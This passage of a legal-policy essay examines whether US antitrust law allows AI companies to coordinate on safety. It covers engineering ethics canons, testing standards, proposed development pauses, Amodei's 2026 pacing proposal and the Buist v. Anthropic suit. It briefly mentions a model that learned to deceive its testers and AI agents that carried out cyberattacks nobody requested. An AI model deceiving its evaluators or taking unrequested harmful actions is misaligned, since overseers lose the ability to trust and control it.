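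The first, NSPE's *Public Health and Safety* (2015), concerned an engineer writing code for equipment that monitors air pollution at power plants. The code made the equipment record less pollution at times of peak energy use. Company officials said this would make the equipment last longer and give customers better value. The board ruled that writing such code would be unethical. It warned that customers might break pollution laws as a result, but accepted that they could also benefit from the feature. The ruling mainly protected the public, a kind of benefit that O'Keefe's third condition leaves out.

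In the second case, NSPE's *Public Health, Safety and Welfare*, an administrator at a state university wanted to save money by cutting the emergency exit lights from a warehouse conversion. The board was surely right to tell the engineer to stand firm, but the building code already required the lights, so the ruling hardly restricted competition any further.

O'Keefe also takes comfort from the lack of lawsuits, saying that to O'Keefe's knowledge only the 1978 case had challenged an engineering canon under the antitrust laws, but there were others. The Department of Justice (1972) sued the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), which had about 64,000 members, over its rule against price competition, and filed a proposed settlement the same day. The architects' institute faced a similar charge and also settled, according to ASCE (2007). Around 1980 the department sued a council of consulting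 engineers over its bidding ban, and that case also ended in a consent decree, according to Engineering Inc.'s *The History of ACEC* (2009).

In 1975 the civil engineers' society suspended two executives who had quoted a price for work on a Bangkok waterworks while another firm was negotiating for the job. It charged them with attempting "to supplant another engineer", under a canon that did not mention price. Cannella (1977), in *United States v. American Soc. of Civil Engineers*, held the society in contempt of its earlier settlement and ordered it to reinstate them. The judge let the canon stand but told the society not to use it against price quotations. A group that writes an AI canon without mentioning price could face the same legal trouble, depending on how it enforces the canon.

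All these suits were about price, so O'Keefe may still be right that nobody has sued over a safety canon. But that is most likely because existing safety canons take little business away from anyone. When an engineering society's boiler code was used against Hydrolevel's product, Hydrolevel sued and won. Someone would also sue over a canon that kept a leading AI system off the market.

### Two canons compared

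Suppose a society of AI engineers is considering two rules. One requires members to test a system for specified dangers and give customers the results before release. The other bars members for a year from training any system larger than today's largest.

The testing rule fits O'Keefe's conditions well. It doesn't limit what anyone may build or charge, and it gives buyers information that developers have but buyers lack. Developers also have a good reason to adopt it together, because buyers can compare results only if developers run the same tests.

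It also resembles something the Society's ethics board has already asked of engineers. NSPE's *Software Design Testing* (1996) concerned software for facilities such as nuclear and water plants that met existing standards but might fail upcoming draft standards. More tests would cost a lot, delay the software by at least six months and put the company at a disadvantage. The board ruled that the engineer had to recommend the tests and explain why, so that the company could make "an informed decision". It left the decision to the company. Twenty years later, in NSPE's *Public Health, Safety, and Welfare*, a case about driverless cars, the board similarly told an engineer to voice any safety concerns and, if necessary, propose further study before anyone used the system.

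The testing rule could still break the law. Established companies might design tests that a rival's system was bound to fail, or tests so expensive that small developers would give up. A court would ask who wrote the tests and whether cheaper ones would have worked. These are ordinary questions about a safety standard, though, and a carefully run society could answer them.

The one-year ban would be much harder to defend. It limits development directly, and footnote 29 does not clearly help, because members would still sell AI up to a fixed size. The ban applies to every large system, including any that prove safe, and to every customer, including those who understand the risks and want the system anyway. Its natural defence is that developers in a race will be careless, but O'Keefe notes in footnote 10 that this argument closely resembles the one that lost. Felstead sees a considerable risk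 that courts would condemn an agreement between companies to pause development as illegal per se. Calling the agreement a canon would not help much if most of the people able to train such systems belonged to the society.

The society's best argument would be that the field needs the year to develop tests that buyers can rely on. That argument at least concerns what buyers know. But a court would ask why engineers could not develop the tests while training continued, and the reason may be that the systems could become dangerous before the tests were ready. The society would then again be defending the ban as protection from the dangers of competition.

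The testing rule, however, does much less about those dangers, because a customer who learns that a system is good at attacking computer networks may buy it for that reason. O'Keefe's own proposal, a canon against building unsafe AI, falls between the two rules. Its chances of surviving an antitrust challenge depend on the definition of "unsafe", which O'Keefe leaves open. The canon is close to a product standard if "unsafe" means that a system has failed a published test of whether it does what its buyers expect, but it is close to the one-year ban if the word covers any system powerful enough to threaten the public.

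## Which safety agreements between AI companies could be lawful?

AI companies compete for customers, so a safety agreement between them is horizontal. They also can't present it as a profession's code of ethics, which O'Keefe suggests engineers might do. The legal risk depends mainly on how firmly each company promises to hold back products it would otherwise build or sell. Pausing alone is the safest, followed by sharing safety research, setting common testing standards and signing separate contracts with a shared auditor. A formal coordinated pause is the riskiest.

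### From pausing alone to pausing together

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company that stops developing a system on its own does not violate it, even if the company hopes that rivals will follow. But rivals may not follow. In an essay that Felstead discusses, Anthropic's research institute wrote that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. The institute also wrote that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. A conditional offer like this is legally riskier than silence because it can become an agreement if rivals accept it, and the FTC has brought cases against firms that merely invited competitors to collude.

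Companies that share safety research might tell each other how a model learned to deceive its testers and which training method stopped it. Sharing this doesn't require any company to produce less, and customers may get safer products sooner. But rivals who discuss a flaw in an unreleased model may also reveal when they plan to release it, and a plaintiff could use that exchange as evidence that they agreed to delay releases.

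Common testing standards go further because they affect what companies sell. Like the testing rule for engineers, an agreement to run the same tests and publish the results is fairly safe legally if it meets the conditions in *Allied Tube* for an unbiased standard. The legal risk rises sharply if the companies also agree not to release systems that fail, because they are then enforcing the standard jointly.

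The two riskiest arrangements are versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which Felstead calls the most developed proposal for a pause. Under the scheme, developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the others, once notified, stop work on similar models. Work resumes after the danger has been investigated and the models meet defined safety thresholds.

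In one version, each company signs its own contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend than a direct agreement, but still risky because one company's failed test stops another company's work. Suppose a test shows that company A's model can help design a biological weapon. If the auditor tells only A to stop, A is keeping a promise about its own product. But if the auditor must also stop company B, whose similar model hasn't failed a test, the two contracts work much like an agreement between A and B. Courts have sometimes treated separate contracts with a middleman as an agreement among the companies when each company signed because its rivals were signing too.

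If the companies formally promise each other to pause, a court could treat the promise as an output restriction and hold it illegal per se. Felstead quotes a 1984 case on televised college football, in which the Supreme Court said that price fixing and output limits between competitors are "ordinarily condemned as a matter of law". The Court did not apply the per se rule in that case because teams must agree on some things to offer a football season, whereas AI companies can sell their products without an agreement.

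An agreement to slow research can also raise antitrust problems, even if current production continues. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the leading American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled, so the court never ruled on the merits.

Felstead's most important point is that a plaintiff could use the features that make a pause work to prove an agreement. Companies will not stop unless they know their rivals have stopped, so a credible pause needs firm commitments, notification, inspections and penalties for cheating. Each of these could help show that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A looser arrangement would be easier to defend, but companies could ignore it more easily. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI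 laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. No laboratory paused, although tens of thousands of people signed the letter.

### Whether catastrophe changes the argument

Even if a pause were not illegal per se, its main justification would probably fail. The usual argument for a pause, that competition on speed makes companies careless, is the one that failed for the engineers under the rule of reason in 1978.

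Felstead sees some merit in the reply that the most advanced AI is different in kind. A court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a test, because the harm from such AI could be catastrophic and fall mainly on outsiders.

AI could cause harm on a larger scale than a badly designed bridge, which does not endanger people in other countries. But the 1978 opinion did not depend on how many people might die, and the rule of reason does not consider harm to outsiders. The difference in scale is a strong reason for Congress to change the law, but it gives a trial judge much less reason to uphold a safety agreement.

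A judge who feared a disaster might still avoid ordering the companies to resume work, perhaps by finding that the plaintiffs had not proved an agreement, but no company's lawyers could count on that. According to Felstead, the lawyers would first ask whether the company wants to spend years in court, facing triple damages, follow-on class actions and state attorneys general, who can sue even when federal officials choose not to.

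### Amodei's proposal and *Buist v. Anthropic*

The question became urgent on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies slow down together. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in a recent incident involving OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Under his proposal, Anthropic would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, whether or not other companies did the same. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

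Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting the training of models, and conceded that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging". The essay also promised developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is an honest explanation of why companies would want to act together, but antitrust lawyers will recognize the reasoning, because the engineers' ban on competitive bidding also meant that careful engineers would not lose work to cheaper ones.

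Amodei wanted the US government to mediate the talks "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A waiver for conversations might not cover an agreement to slow down that resulted from them.

OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all responded favourably the same day. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), Altman said two days after the essay that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

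On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in northern California. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and seek triple damages and an injunction. They say they do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

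The complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, and cites no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. It treats Amodei's essay as the offer and the other leaders' replies as the acceptance, and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs also argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

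These are allegations, and the press had reported no ruling or formal answer from the companies by early December 2026. To survive a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and similar opinions are not enough. An executive who praises a proposal has not necessarily committed to it, and Amodei wrote in his essay that some of the coordination would need government support. The request for a waiver is also weak evidence, because a company that wants to obey the law has good reason to ask for one before coordinating.

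Lehane's statement is more damaging because it concerns actual joint work. But if the companies' staff compared testing methods, they were doing the kind of safety research that antitrust law tolerates fairly well. If they discussed release schedules, the plaintiffs have a much better case, though not clearly against SpaceXAI, which Lehane did not name in Stan's account. To win damages, the plaintiffs must also show that the alleged agreement has already cost them money, so a plan to slow down in the future would not be enough.

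According to Stan, the complaint does not claim that the companies' safety fears are fake. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies control its safety. If the court considers the companies' reasons, proving that those reasons were sincere may therefore help the companies no more than it helped the engineers.

### Ways to reduce the risk

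Companies that want to cooperate need protection from both the government and private plaintiffs, but most of the proposed remedies protect them better from the government.

| Measure | Federal government suits | Private suits for triple damages | Does it cover a coordinated pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust exemption | Barred for the conduct it names | Barred for the conduct it names | Only if Congress includes it |
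| Legal duty to stop | Obeying the law is not a conspiracy | Obeying the law is not a conspiracy | Yes, because the law replaces the agreement |
| Agency guidelines | Less likely if companies follow them | Still possible | They could promise rule-of-reason review by the agencies |
| Business review letter | Unlikely for the conduct described | Still possible | Only if the Justice Department accepts the plan |
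| Joint-research and standards statutes | Still possible, under the rule of reason | Actual damages only, for those who qualify and notify the government | Almost certainly not |

Felstead considers a legal duty the cleanest solution, but the least likely in the near term. Congress would set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and developers who crossed them would have to stop. By November, Amodei was also concentrating on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, pacing and "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and described steps that Anthropic was taking on its own. The 1978 ruling left the engineers free both to lobby for a law and to act alone. In the same essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so he is asking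 for something milder than the Alaga and Schuett scheme.

Congress had considered a narrow exemption before Amodei's first essay. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured one in the annual defence policy legislation earlier in the year. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that a bill Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff backed in July would exempt AI companies that share information about threats. The bill would make lawyers less nervous about useful conversations, but it would mostly protect companies that already run little risk, and it would not legalise an agreement to slow down. Congress would also have to say whether the exemption overrides state antitrust laws.

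Two Republican senators rejected antitrust exemptions for AI companies on 15 September, according to Politico coverage reposted by Mark (2026) in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*. Josh Hawley said "Absolutely not" and objected to letting three or four of the most powerful companies in history "collude together". Ted Cruz called it "lunacy" for companies to warn of disaster while trying to lock in their monopoly, and suggested that they simply stop. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were, however, pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported the same day in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

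The Trump administration has also been hostile. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety regulation while seeking exemptions so they could agree to limit development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October the administration dismissed the companies' bid as an attempt to keep rivals out, or "moat-digging" in the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That article describes a request for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, which is much broader than Amodei's waiver for conversations.

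In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides leadership. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. A leader has an interest in rules that slow everyone down, even if it sincerely believes in them. This is a strong objection to an exemption whose terms the companies choose, but a weaker one to a narrow exemption for talks that outsiders attend and can report on.

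The executive branch can already grant something close to an antitrust waiver. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 gives companies an antitrust defence, including against private suits, when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored for national defence. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. Using the law to slow AI development would be unusual, since it is meant mainly to increase supplies, and an administration that talks of AI companies trying to shield themselves from competition seems unlikely to try it.

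Federal agencies can issue guidelines without new legislation. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In March 2026, Felstead urged them in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, to reinstate and update such guidance and to say that good-faith safety research would get rule-of-reason review. By late June the two agencies had opened a joint public inquiry into the subject, and several submissions asked them to protect AI safety work.

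The inquiry does not seem to have settled the matter by mid-November. Antitrust experts were still calling for guidance then, in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, had asked them whether agreements to slow AI for safety need special protection. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance, and one warned of the "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

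Several papers favoured business review letters, in which the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. A letter would suit a detailed plan, such as joint testing by named companies with a named auditor, but it would not stop the companies' subscribers from suing.

One of the Chamber's experts objected to any approach that lets agencies or courts weigh safety benefits against harm to competition, saying that the 1978 ruling in the engineers' case arguably precludes it. The expert preferred guidance to an exemption because agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily. But guidance can't override the ruling. Although agencies can choose which cases to bring, they can't change which benefits the Supreme Court allows lower courts to count.

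The existing statutes on joint research help more with private suits. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and participants who notify the government face only actual damages instead of triple damages. A joint laboratory that develops safety tests could qualify. But the Act generally does not cover agreements that restrict what members research outside the venture, so a pause would almost certainly fall outside it. In 2004, Congress extended similar protection to standards bodies with open and balanced procedures, but not to the companies that participate in those bodies.

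Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies can lawfully do more safety work together than the dispute over an antitrust waiver suggests. This is probably true of joint research and testing. The companies could begin much of that work now, with a lawyer supervising and notice to the government, while they ask Congress for permission to agree on how fast they develop AI.
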